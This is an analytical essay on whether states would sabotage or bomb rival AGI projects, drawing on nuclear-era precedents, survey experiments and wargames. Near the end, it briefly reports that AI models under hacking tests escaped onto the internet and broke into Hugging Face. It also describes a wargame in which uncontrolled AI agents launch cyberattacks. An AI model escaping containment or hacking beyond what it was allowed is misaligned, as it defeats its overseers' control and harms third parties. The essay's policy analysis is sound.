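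This limits Fearon's argument as a forecast of behaviour, though it may still be good advice. The first premise of deterrence that Delaney lists in IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* is that China would expect to be left almost powerless if the United States had superintelligence. Mazarr grants that perceptions matter at least as much as reality, but thinks leaders will see that progress is gradual and that this will calm them. As evidence, he cites reports that Chinese experts do not foresee a moment of profound strategic disadvantage.

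Mueller is less confident that a realistic view of war would be enough to restrain a leader. A leader deciding whether to attack compares war with the expected alternative, so a desperate government may choose a war with poor prospects, as Japan did in 1941. He thinks China's leaders could be similarly desperate if they faced a decisive defeat in the race to AGI. They might instead be content to let the Americans build AGI first and then copy them, or doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

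Mueller advises the leading state not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces, because that could frighten its rival into attacking. But he concedes that the American government has little influence over such claims compared with companies that need to attract investment. These companies' promises of transformative power may do more than Beijing's own statements to make a Chinese attack believable.

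Even so, Mueller notes that leaders tend to avoid wars they know are very risky. He expects wars between great powers to remain the easiest to deter, because leaders can see so clearly how much they would lose. Smaller attacks may look safer and cheaper, or easier to conceal. He is certain that some would carry little or no risk of nuclear retaliation, although neither side is likely to know in advance exactly how far it could go.

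## The view that only covert sabotage is a believable threat

People who hold this middle view expect governments to covertly sabotage each other's AI projects, mainly through cyberattacks, but not to launch strikes. In an essay for IAPS, Delaney ranks the attacks China might make on American AI by severity, from cyberattacks and unattributed sabotage through missile strikes to nuclear detonations. He thinks their likelihood falls steeply as severity rises. Cyberattacks, he notes, are already a normal part of rivalry between states. China also seems to have no long-range missile that the United States could recognise as non-nuclear, so even a limited strike might look like the start of a nuclear war.

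### Stuxnet

The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant around 2010. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (Healey and Jervis, 2020) treats it as an American and Israeli attack, and cites a New York Times report that an order from President Obama sped up the cyberattacks on Iran. The United States had bombers that could reach the plant, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. If leaders preferred sabotage to bombing even against Iran, they would have more reason to prefer it against a nuclear-armed rival.

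But Iran had not yet built a bomb, so a delay was useful in itself, and there would still be time to try something else if sabotage failed. A leader who thought a rival was weeks from superintelligence might not have that time. The United States also later bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Stuxnet is therefore better evidence that leaders try sabotage first than that they would never go further.

### Delay without denial

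MIRI estimates that Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. It expects attacks on AI hardware to be similarly limited, because operators could contain an attack before it spread to most of their machines. In the tabletop exercises mentioned earlier, players often ordered covert sabotage, and not even strikes halted AI development. But the organisers of such games decide how much damage each attack does, so the results are better evidence of what players will order than of what an attack can achieve.

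MIRI's doubts about whether an attack would work apply to both covert and open attacks, since missiles might also miss too many targets. Its doubts about whether states would be willing to attack apply mainly to open attacks, which would do more diplomatic damage and carry a greater risk of escalation. A threat of covert sabotage is therefore more believable, but the prospect of only a delay may not deter the rival. Adding a threat of punishment would again raise the question of whether leaders would carry it out.

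Sabotage by both sides might even help the leading state. Suppose the leading state is 12 months from fully automated AI research and the trailing state is 15 months away. If sabotage slows each state's research by a quarter, they will need 16 and 20 months, and the lead will grow from three months to four. The trailing state can narrow the gap only if its sabotage is more effective. If its own research slows by only a tenth while the leading state's slows by a quarter, the gap will shrink to less than a month.

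### Delaney's estimate

Delaney has put numbers on the wider argument that threats and attacks would hold back a bid for superintelligence. For simplicity, he assumes that the United States is ahead and China is the attacker.

| Premise | Delaney's credence |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | about 70% |
| If so, China carries out attacks that delay American AI development by at least six months | about 60% |
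| If both of these hold, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 per cent. Delaney says he is treating the premises as largely independent, but his wording implies that the second and third figures are conditional on the earlier premises, and in that case the multiplication doesn't require independence. If he instead judged each premise on its own, the chance that all three hold could be anything from zero to 60 per cent, depending on how they are related.

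One likely connection between the premises would raise the figure. Delaney notes that China would be less willing to attack if it expected a forceful American response. Suppose China can partly tell which response to expect, and attacks 80 per cent of the time when the United States would back down but only 30 per cent of the time when it would not. The overall chance of an attack is still 60 per cent, but the chance that all three premises hold rises to about 34 per cent. A connection that lowers the figure is also plausible, because an attack severe enough to cause a six-month delay might make Americans angrier and less willing to back down. If the chance of their backing down after such an attack were 40 per cent, the chance that all three premises hold would fall to about 17 per cent.

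The second premise also combines will with capability. A reader who commented on the IAPS essay put the chance that China would attempt low-level sabotage at 95 per cent, but the chance that it would launch direct strikes at only about 20 per cent. This is one person's guess, but it illustrates the middle view. If covert sabotage were that likely and had a 40 per cent chance of causing a six-month delay, sabotage alone would have a 38 per cent chance of satisfying the premise. A project a year from completion would have to lose a third of its speed to finish six months late.

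A six-month delay is a high bar if the trailing state only wants to overtake a rival three months ahead, but it may be too low if that state fears superintelligence itself, because the danger returns when the delay ends. The premise also requires an attack, although a deterrent threat works best when nobody has to carry it out. Delaney recognises that the American government might decide not to race if it expected China to attack and expected to back down itself. If the second premise is read literally, his 25 per cent leaves out that outcome, but his conclusion covers threats as well as attacks.

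### What secrecy costs

Secrecy makes sabotage easier to order but harder to use as a threat. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) illustrates the problem with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a device that would deter any attack but has not yet told anyone about it. Unlike a missile, which still works after an enemy learns of it, a technique that exploits a hidden flaw may stop working because the enemy can fix the flaw. If a government claims to have such a technique without revealing it, the enemy may not believe the claim.

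In the 1960s the United States became very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret, fearing that the Soviets would make their submarines quieter. A spy ring eventually revealed the secret, the Soviets responded, and the Americans needed years to regain some of the tracking ability they had lost. Green and Long advise concealing a capability that is hard to replace and easy to counter. Their later article, *Conceal or Reveal?*, finds that states are more likely to reveal a capability if they could duplicate it and the adversary might struggle to counter it. Secret access to a rival's AI laboratory would usually be the kind of capability to conceal, because the laboratory could close the security gap once it knew where to look.

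A government therefore has to hide the means of sabotage that its rival expects it to use, though it can display the missiles that its rival doubts it would fire. This secrecy is less of a problem for convincing the rival that it would attack, since a state known for past cyberattacks hardly needs to prove that it would try again. But to decide whether stopping its AI development is worthwhile, the rival also needs some idea of how much damage the next attack would do, and the government cannot easily show that without revealing its methods.

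Deception can partly solve this problem. In the 1980s, according to Green and Long, the United States apparently let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft worked while feeding them false information about how. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter the aircraft. Delaney suggests that China might merely claim to have tampered with American AI models. The American government might then hesitate to trust those models with military work, because the claim would be hard to disprove.

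An attack can also send a message if the rival government recognises it, even if the public never hears of it. Carson and Yarhi-Milo, in *Covert Communication*, argue that governments have used covert action to show resolve, drawing on American and Soviet interventions in Angola and Afghanistan. O’Rourke (2017), in *Article Review 76*, lists their three reasons for thinking such signals can be believable: the government spends resources it cannot get back, it risks escalation by the other side, and its leader risks trouble at home if the operation is exposed.

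O'Rourke objects that open action involves more of all three, so a rival could take the choice of secrecy as a sign of weakness. She counted 66 covert American attempts at regime change during the Cold War and only 6 open ones. In some of the covert cases, including Guatemala in 1954, officials knew that an invasion was more likely to succeed but didn't think the stakes justified one. Carson and Yarhi-Milo answer that when open action is impractical, covert action looks resolute because observers compare it with doing nothing.

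This answer fits the United States and China fairly well, since fear of nuclear war constrains both. It also weakens the idea that sabotage could show a readiness to go further. If China sees American sabotage as a sign of resolve because it thinks strikes are out of the question, it cannot also take the sabotage as a sign that strikes will follow. The sabotage can show only that the United States is willing to commit more sabotage, which may be enough if the damage is serious.

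### Whether sabotage provokes less retaliation

The appeal of covert sabotage depends on its low risk of starting a war. With the illustrative figures used earlier, which put that risk at 2 per cent, a leader would order sabotage if the chance of disaster from the rival's project was above 20 per cent. If the risk of war were 6 per cent, that threshold would rise to 40 per cent, the same as for a large strike.

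The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider described in Good Authority how they tested the way Americans might respond to different kinds of attack. Almost 1,100 people, recruited through an online labour market, each read about an attack on critical American infrastructure. The accounts varied in the means of attack (cyberattack, airstrike or nuclear weapon) and the severity of the consequences. When a cyberattack killed thousands of Americans, 42 per cent of respondents supported airstrikes in return. Support was 55 per cent after a conventional attack and 62 per cent after a nuclear one. *Responding to Uncertainty* summarises Kreps and Schneider's 2019 conclusion that the public is less likely to support retaliation for a cyberattack than for a physical attack with the same effects.

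The 13-point gap is meaningful, but two in five respondents still wanted to bomb the attacker. Sabotage of a training run would probably kill nobody, so it should provoke a milder reaction. *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace* (Leal and Musgrave, 2023) found that Americans favour responding to cyberattacks in kind but become more willing to escalate as damage and deaths increase. Kreps and Schneider report that American decision-makers in war games were more likely to ignore cyberattacks than to respond with military force. *What do we know about cyber escalation?* (Jensen and Valeriano, 2019) concludes from simulations and surveys that cyber operations can give leaders a way to avoid escalation.

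A denial may reduce the pressure to retaliate even when it is hard to believe. In *Denying the Obvious*, Bloch and McManus (2024) told 954 Americans that independent observers had identified Iranian ships as the attackers of American oil tankers. Some read that Iran admitted the attack, and others read that Iran denied it. The denial lowered the wish to escalate by nearly 14 points on a 100-point scale. The effect was less than a quarter as large in another experiment, with 492 people, in which the evidence included satellite images and foreign intelligence. Bloch and McManus warn that denials may matter less when the attacker is militarily stronger than Iran, because people may already be reluctant to escalate.

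*Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026) complicates this view. It reports a survey experiment in which 735 West Point cadets chose how the United States should respond to an attack on its troops in Somalia. The scenarios varied in whether it was a cyberattack or an armed attack, and whether it came from Iran's army, insurgents sponsored by Iran or insurgents with no named sponsor. The more deniable the attack, the more likely the cadets were to choose an escalatory response, but the less intense that response tended to be.

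The study's definition of escalation may explain part of the first result. An armed response to a cyberattack counts as escalation, but an armed attack on Iran in response to one by Iran's army counts as proportionate. Cadets could therefore escalate more easily after a cyberattack than after an open armed attack. The lower intensity of the response probably matters more to a leader considering sabotage, but the first result still suggests that deniability does not guarantee restraint.

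None of these experiments involved an attack on an AI project or a crisis with China. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) notes that studies have found little correlation between cyberattacks and escalation, and that scholars attribute this to how little damage most cyberattacks do. That finding is a poor guide to how a country would respond to sabotage that delays a project it considers vital by six months. Governments may not ignore an attack powerful enough to deter, even though they have been content to ignore weaker ones.

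Timing could also matter, because a government that discovers an intrusion during a crisis may not be able to tell spying from preparation for an attack, and might strike first. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* cautions against relying on cyber operations to calm such a crisis, because no one has yet seen them used in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed peers.

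## What leaders did about rivals' nuclear programmes

Several leaders have learned that a hostile state was close to building its first nuclear weapons, and have had to decide whether to attack a programme that might change the balance of power. They had to choose between a war now and a stronger enemy later, with poor intelligence, and only some of them attacked.

### China, 1961–64

President Kennedy was alarmed enough by China's nuclear programme to look for ways of destroying it. Burr and Richelson (2000) reconstructed the deliberations from declassified documents in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*. One adviser recalled that Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test would probably be the worst event of the 1960s. Another official remembered him musing that "an anonymous airplane" might destroy China's facilities, since there were only a couple of them.

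Kennedy first wanted a partner for action against China's nuclear programme. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff advised that open force was unrealistic because China might retaliate and the conflict might spread, but that Soviet cooperation could make China give way quickly. That July Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Khrushchev wasn't interested, and said that China would become more restrained once it had nuclear weapons. In September Kennedy and Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, discussed a commando raid on the nuclear sites. Kennedy doubted that planes carrying 300 to 500 men could reach the sites without being shot down, and he did not want to repeat the Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961.

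Meanwhile Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, studied how much a Chinese bomb would matter. He concluded that it would not alter the real balance of power in Asia, because American forces could devastate China and China could not do the same in return. He therefore expected China's leaders to stay cautious. In April 1964 he completed a second study, on attacking China's nuclear facilities. He thought an attack would delay the programme by perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably have rebuilt underground behind stronger air defences. He also warned that American planners might not know all the targets and that China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases.

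Both of Johnson's conclusions weaken the case for attacking, as the earlier calculation shows. If the Chinese bomb would have been dangerous for 20 years and an attack would have removed five of them, r is 0.25. With the other values from the starting case, q must then exceed 0.48, twice the original threshold, to justify an attack. If the loss L is also 40 instead of 100, no value of q is high enough.

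By then Lyndon Johnson was president. On 15 September 1964 his senior advisers decided it was better to let China test a bomb than to take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action", and he agreed the same day. They left open the options of attacking if the United States and China were already fighting, and of approaching Moscow once more. The Soviet ambassador took the Chinese bomb for granted and said it was of no importance to his government. Johnson was weeks away from an election and campaigning as the candidate of peace. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

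American intelligence had been badly wrong about China's nuclear programme. As late as August 1964, the CIA expected no test before the end of the year. Analysts also assumed the first bomb would use plutonium and believed a plant at Baotou contained the reactor to make it. The bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which Robert Johnson had been told might never be finished. A raid on Baotou, the site Kennedy had asked Chiang about, would have left the enrichment plant running.

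Burr and Richelson judge that attacking China's nuclear programme would have done far more harm than good. China promised never to use nuclear weapons first and did not become aggressive towards its neighbours. The case is less useful for judging deterrence because Washington never explicitly threatened China. When an assistant secretary of state suggested in September 1964 that a speech might hint at preventive action, Robert Johnson objected that a warning would help the Chinese foil an attack. The need for secrecy can therefore conflict with deterrence for strikes as well as for sabotage.

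### Osirak and al-Kibar

Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, sent aircraft to bomb Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981. He believed that Saddam Hussein would use it to make nuclear bombs, and he feared a second Holocaust. According to HuffPost's *The Bombing of Osirak*, diplomacy, sabotage and assassination had all failed to stop construction. This sequence fits the MAIM escalation ladder quite well, because the airstrike came after milder measures. Begin also had to act before the reactor was running, because bombing it after that could have spread radioactive material.

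Israel faced few consequences for the attack. Iraq was at war with Iran and did not retaliate. The United Nations Security Council condemned the raid, and the United States briefly held up deliveries of fighter aircraft to Israel. Farley argues in *Israel's Deadly Air Force Took out Saddam Hussein's Only Nuclear Reactor* that the condemnation had little long-term effect and that the strike even became respectable. This partly supports Hendrycks and Khoja's expectation that norms would adapt to attacks on AI, though in this case the approval came after the strike.

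The raid's success is much more doubtful. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which uses new Iraqi sources, finds that the raid led Iraq to start a covert weapons programme, though by a slower and more difficult technical route. The new programme was grossly inefficient, but within a decade it had brought Iraq to the threshold of a bomb. Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* adds that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. *The Begin Doctrine*, from the Israeli research institute INSS, takes the opposite view and credits the attacks on Iraq and Syria with delaying both programmes for much longer than technical setbacks would have.

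In Iraq's case, the two accounts are easier to reconcile if one distinguishes between destroying the reactor and ending Iraq's intention to build a bomb. Israel destroyed the reactor in 1981, and Iraq never made a weapon. But the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections after it stopped Iraq's covert programme, and nobody could have counted on those at the time of the raid. Without them, the raid might have left Israel facing a more determined Iraq with better-hidden facilities.

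An attack on AI could have a similar effect. A government whose companies had been building AI mainly for profit might respond to sabotage by taking over the work and moving it to a secret site. The attack would then delay the rival by some months but lead to the military project the attacker had feared.

In 2007 Israel found that Syria was secretly building a reactor at al-Kibar, in its eastern desert, with North Korean help. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. American intelligence agencies were confident that the building was a reactor but had little evidence of the other facilities a weapons programme would need. Bush preferred diplomacy, so Olmert ordered an Israeli airstrike, which destroyed the building that September.

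Israel then said nothing, and officially admitted the raid only in 2018. This silence let President Assad of Syria claim that the target was a disused military building, and he did not retaliate. The raid kept some of the advantages of covert sabotage, but that would be hard to repeat with an attack on a large data centre. The public had never heard of al-Kibar, whereas many people could see the smoke from a data centre and millions might notice within minutes that a major AI service had gone down.

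### North Korea, 1994

The Clinton administration had publicly insisted that North Korea could not have nuclear weapons. In the spring of 1994 North Korea began removing fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon, and it could extract enough plutonium from that fuel for several bombs. The Pentagon prepared a plan to destroy the site with a conventional strike. Defence Secretary William Perry thought the strike would succeed but would probably start a war.

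North Korea had thousands of artillery pieces, many within range of Seoul. American commanders expected a war to cause hundreds of thousands of casualties in its first three months, not counting civilians. Clinton moved towards sanctions and military reinforcements, which were also dangerous because North Korea had said it would treat sanctions as an act of war. Former president Jimmy Carter then flew to Pyongyang and returned with the outline of a deal. In October North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and new reactors, but it tested its first bomb 12 years later.

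Unlike the American planners of 1963, Perry was confident about the target and the means. By his account, the obstacle was North Korea's retaliation, most of which it could carry out with ordinary artillery. American intelligence suspected that North Korea had enough plutonium for one or two bombs, so Clinton could not entirely rule out a nuclear response. In the calculation, r was high and so was w × W. China's ability to retaliate against the United States today is far greater than North Korea's was then.

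The crisis also makes it harder to sort leaders into those who would attack and those who would not. Clinton had not ruled out a strike when Carter's visit gave him an alternative. A rival could be reassured that he held back, or could conclude that he might have attacked if the talks had failed.

### Iran, 2025–26

Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign against Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined it to hit the most heavily protected nuclear sites. Israeli leaders said that an Iranian bomb would threaten their country's existence and that Iran might be close to having one. American intelligence agencies had judged in March that Iran was not building a weapon, but Iran had a large stock of uranium enriched most of the way to weapons grade. The attackers therefore acted because Iran could soon build a bomb, without agreed evidence that it had decided to. A government considering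 an attack on an AI project would probably be in the same position.

The campaign destroyed or badly damaged most of Iran's enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). It also left outsiders able to see far less of the programme. On 12 June 2025 Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog. Inspectors were due there on 13 June, the day the bombing began. As of November 2026 they had not been allowed in, and the agency did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

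EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reported that the IAEA also cannot establish how much of the uranium there is now or where it is. The agency's estimate of 440.9 kilograms dates from the day of the first attack. A copy of an AI model would be even easier to move, since it fits on a handful of disks, while the uranium would fill a few vehicles. An attack that wrecks the machinery but misses the uranium or the model may leave the attacker knowing less about the danger than before.

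Eight months later, on 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked again, starting a much bigger war and killing Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many senior officials. They had several aims besides the nuclear programme, but nuclear facilities were again among the targets, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Iran fired missiles and drones at American allies in the region and blocked the Strait of Hormuz, which caused a global fuel crisis. A memorandum signed in June was supposed to end the war, but in early December, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026), talks had stalled, the two sides were still exchanging strikes and the American navy was blockading Iran's ports.

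These attacks are the best recent evidence that leaders will use force against a programme they fear, and will do so again. Iran could retaliate with a large missile arsenal and disrupt the world's oil supply, but this did not deter the attackers. Iran is therefore a reasonable comparison for Hendrycks and Khoja to use.

However, such threats have a poor record as deterrents. Israel and the United States threatened for years to bomb Iran's nuclear sites, and Iran kept enriching uranium until they did. Either its leaders did not believe the threat or they thought giving way would be worse. Being bombed did not change their position either. The title of CBS News' *Iran War Updates* quoted a vow not to part with a "single particle" of enriched material.

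The timing of the attacks may have made giving way look even less attractive. Iran was negotiating over its programme before both the 2025 and 2026 campaigns. Euronews' *US launches new strikes on Iran as Trump claims progress in talks* (2026) reported that American forces struck again in November while the president was describing progress. Iran's foreign minister complained in December that every negotiation with the Americans had ended in war or a broken agreement. He had an interest in saying so, but the attacks gave Iran little reason to think it would be safer if it stopped enriching uranium. China's leaders could likewise doubt that meeting American demands on AI would make them safer.

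### What predicts an attack

Attacks on nuclear programmes are uncommon but not extremely rare. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, finds that states have targeted nuclear facilities or materials in non-nuclear states more than a dozen times since 1941, and have seriously considered doing so on other occasions. Several of the attacks took place during wars already under way, such as the Second World War and the Iran-Iraq War of the 1980s.

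Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, studied when states attacked other countries' nuclear programmes, or seriously considered it, between 1941 and 2000. States were more likely to do so if they had previously fought the country building the bomb, if that country was highly autocratic, or if the two had divergent foreign policy interests. The prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter them. Fuhrmann and Kreps conclude that states will accept substantial harm if they believe a particular country's bomb would seriously threaten them.

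Another team reran the analysis with the original data and code and obtained the same estimate for past violent conflict, which was significant at the 1 per cent level. This rules out a computing error, but there were so few attacks that the results are still sensitive to how one classifies a few cases.

If the pattern carried over to AI, it would support the view that states attack when they feel their survival is at stake. It would also make an American attack on Chinese AI more likely than the reverse, since only China is an autocracy. Most writing on MAIM, however, assumes that the trailing state would attack. The United States and China fit the condition about past fighting less well. Their troops fought each other in Korea, but that war ended in 1953, whereas Israel had far more recent reasons to fear its targets.

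These conditions describe pairs of states, but leaders of the same state may choose differently. Whitlark (2021), in *All Options on the Table*, argues that leaders' own beliefs are the most important influence on whether they choose preventive force. She used archives to compare American presidents from Kennedy to George W. Bush and several Israeli prime ministers. According to a review of her earlier work published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, leaders take office with views about what happens when nuclear weapons spread. Those who think the spread is dangerous and doubt that deterrence would contain it consider preventive war, while others facing a similar programme may not consider it at all.

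Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson faced the same Chinese nuclear programme within a year of each other and had many of the same advisers. Kennedy called the prospect of a Chinese bomb menacing and pushed for options, while Johnson was much calmer. The comparison is an imperfect test of how much a leader's beliefs matter, because the situation had also changed. By September 1964 the Soviets had turned down an American approach, Robert Johnson had analysed a possible attack in a study Kennedy never saw, and an election was close. Neither president ordered an attack, so nobody can know whether Kennedy would have kept his view after hearing the same advice.

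If Whitlark is right, a threat can become more or less credible when a new leader takes office. A nuclear programme may take ten or twenty years, so a rival has time to wait for a less aggressive leader. Suppose the rival thinks the current leader would attack with probability 0.7 and the likely successor with probability 0.2. If it would stop only when the probability of attack is above 0.5, it should wait for the successor before continuing. The fully automated AI research that Hendrycks and Khoja want to deter might take only months, so the rival would usually have to deal with whoever was in office. That leader's beliefs about AI could matter more than decades of national policy.

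### No target could answer with nuclear weapons

Iraq in 1981, Syria in 2007 and Iran in 2025 and 2026 had no nuclear weapons when they were attacked, while the attackers, Israel and the United States, did. China also had none while Kennedy and Johnson were deliberating over whether to attack it. A partial exception is the Gulf War of 1991, when Iraq fired missiles towards Israel's reactor at Dimona although Israel was widely believed to have nuclear weapons. But Israel already had its arsenal, so Iraq could not have been trying to stop it from becoming a nuclear power, and the missiles did no serious damage.

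Fuhrmann and Kreps's statistical study has the same limit, because it looked at attacks on states without nuclear weapons. Its finding that retaliation mattered little covers only the kinds such states can threaten, mainly missiles, terrorism and conventional war. It doesn't show that nuclear retaliation matters as little.

The record also doesn't firmly establish that nuclear weapons deter preventive attacks. No state has bombed a nuclear-armed rival's programme to stop it from getting stronger, but that could be because states were afraid to attack or because much of the reason to attack had gone once the rival had the bomb. With AI, for the first time on this scale, the reason to attack could remain even though the rival is nuclear-armed, because the United States and China already have nuclear weapons while the technology they fear is unfinished. The nearest precedent is from 1969, five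 years after China's first nuclear test, when the Soviet Union threatened to attack China's nuclear sites but did not do so.

The cases suggest that a rival's nuclear arsenal would make a leader less willing to attack. Kennedy's advisers worried about what China might do to Taiwan, and Clinton's worried about what North Korea might do to Seoul. Both presidents led a country that was far stronger than its opponent and in little danger at home. An American president considering a strike on Chinese data centres would have to consider nuclear retaliation against American cities. A leader who was deterred by the lesser danger would have to fear AI much more than Clinton feared a North Korean bomb to order such a strike.

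Robert Johnson could argue that a Chinese bomb was tolerable because America would remain the stronger power. An adviser today might believe that superintelligence would end American power altogether, and so could not make that argument. The nuclear record therefore gives little support to the claim that no leader would attack, but it gives even less to a threat that works only if the rival is sure it would be carried out.

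A state is more likely to attack a rival's nuclear programme when the two are already at war. In 1964 President Johnson's advisers rejected an unprovoked strike on China's nuclear facilities but kept the option open in case China and the United States were already fighting. Defence Secretary Robert McNamara raised it again that November in connection with bombing North Vietnam. By analogy, an attack on AI sites seems most likely during a war over something else, such as Taiwan, because the attacker would already face many of the consequences of starting a war. The possibility of a wartime attack might lead a government to protect its data centres, but it would not deter a laboratory from automating its research in peacetime.

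### How an AI programme differs

Osirak and al-Kibar were each a single reactor with little use besides research or weapons, and China's programme in 1963 depended on a handful of plants. Even so, Robert Johnson thought American bombers would need too many sorties to destroy them all. AI work is spread over many more sites, most of them commercial. The same data centre may train a new model, store a hospital's records and serve customers in countries outside the dispute. An attacker would have to explain the damage to everyone who relied on the data centre, perhaps including its own companies.

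Commercial ownership also affects what a threat can accomplish. Begin and Olmert could assume that the government they were attacking owned the programme. In AI, company executives may decide how fast to proceed, and a rival state would have to put pressure on them through their government, which might not know exactly what they were doing.

Nuclear programmes have physical milestones that force a rival to decide whether to attack. A reactor becomes dangerous to bomb once it is running, so Begin had a deadline. In 1963 American planners tried to fly a spy plane over Baotou to find out whether the supposed reactor there was already running and therefore too dangerous to bomb. A nuclear test then shows everyone that a country has the bomb. American aircraft collected debris from China's test, and within days scientists knew that the bomb had used uranium.

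AI development has no single event like a first nuclear test, so a leader reluctant to attack will never face a clear deadline, and one who fears a rival's programme can't be sure how long it is safe to wait. China's leaders could announce their bomb and hope it would deter an attack from then on, but a state with a new AI system might struggle to prove what it had, and might prefer not to try.

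## How leaders might judge a rival's AGI project

No head of government has yet had to decide whether to attack a rival's AGI project, so researchers have used role-playing exercises to study the decision. RAND has run the most, with 52 by late 2025, according to RAND's Rich Girven, based on nine imagined AGI crises. Each exercise lasts two hours and has ten to 16 players, whom the organisers choose for their careers and knowledge. The players usually act as the president's senior security advisers. They receive news of a crisis, discuss it, get an update and recommend what the president should do.

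### The RAND exercises

In the Two Moonshots scenario, which RAND ran six times, American intelligence reports that China's leaders have decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks the government for help. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found that the players' advice depended heavily on what they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain. Those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response. Players who worried more about AI's danger to humanity leaned towards an understanding with China, even if it meant giving up some of the US lead.

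In the earlier calculation, a belief in first-mover advantage raises L, the loss from the rival's success. With the other values from the starting case, a leader who puts the chance of that loss at 20 per cent attacks only if L is above 120. Two advisers could agree on how likely China was to succeed and still disagree about attacking if only one of them thought the United States would soon catch up.

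The finding has limits as evidence about war. The players brought their own beliefs to the game, so those who were already hawkish may have been more inclined to think that coming second would be a disaster. An aggressive response also need not be an attack. Predd and colleagues mention countering China's progress and accelerating America's, and many players wanted more investment and looser energy rules. By the second turn an American company appeared to have reached AGI first, which gave the players a much safer way to avoid losing. A leader whose country was clearly behind would not have that option.

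The aggressive players would also have had to bypass the government's normal procedures, which take too long and give doubters several chances to ask for better evidence. The players did not know whether to believe the claims about AI capabilities, and they wanted a quick way to find out whether AGI would give anyone a lasting advantage. Even an adviser who was sure of the answer might have failed to persuade them.

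RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times, each beginning with a huge cyberattack on the United States that nobody can trace. About a week later in the game, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control are responsible. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in another *Infinite Potential* report, found that players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. The scenario has become more plausible since RAND wrote it. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that models being tested on their hacking skills had got onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

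An incident like this could make a leader more afraid of a rival's project without making an attack on it more sensible. If rogue agents have already spread across the world's networks, bombing the laboratory that built them may achieve little. But a president who wrongly blamed a foreign government during that first week might order an attack for a reason unrelated to the race to AGI.

### The Intelligence Rising games

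Players went further in Intelligence Rising, a longer game about the race to build AI powerful enough to transform society. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game takes four to five hours and usually has four teams, which play governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Players often split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing bloc then used military action to stop the winner from deploying its AI.

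This exercise comes closer than the others to the situation that MAIM's supporters describe, and the players often behaved as those supporters would predict. The three facilitators became much more worried about a direct military conflict over AI. They also came to think that a Chinese victory could be acceptable if an agreement guaranteed that Western states would keep their autonomy. If leaders believed such a guarantee, L would fall and the case for attacking would weaken.

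Several teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time, so the games did not always produce a clear loser. When players used force earlier in the game, they mostly did so over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour the American team had cut off all chip exports to China, and the moderator warned that this had made an invasion of Taiwan more likely. Across the games, interrupting chip supplies generally slowed AI development but did not stop it.

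This evidence doesn't support an estimate more precise than "often." An independent specialist interviewed the three facilitators about what they had seen, but the summary of their answers doesn't include how many games ended in an attack or how many losing teams accepted defeat. The facilitators watched almost 200 hours of play and know the game well, but dramatic wars are easier to remember than uneventful games.

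### Why games may overstate the willingness to attack

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, argue that wargames give players a strong bias towards action that real decision-makers do not share. Nobody dies in a wargame, and players do not have to face voters or bereaved families afterwards. A real president could also spend months asking for more intelligence, while a player has perhaps an hour to do something interesting. League and Dawson add that most wargames have too few runs, and too many uncontrolled differences between runs, to support statistical conclusions.

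A small experiment by League and Dawson shows how much a game's rules can matter. They had AI models play two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute. The models avoided war when they could set their own goals, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson instead told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game ended in nuclear war. They ran each version only a few times, and AI models may not play as people do. Still, a game that presents AI as a race may similarly push its players toward conflict. The designers of Intelligence Rising also meant it to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, which gave them a reason to make those risks vivid.

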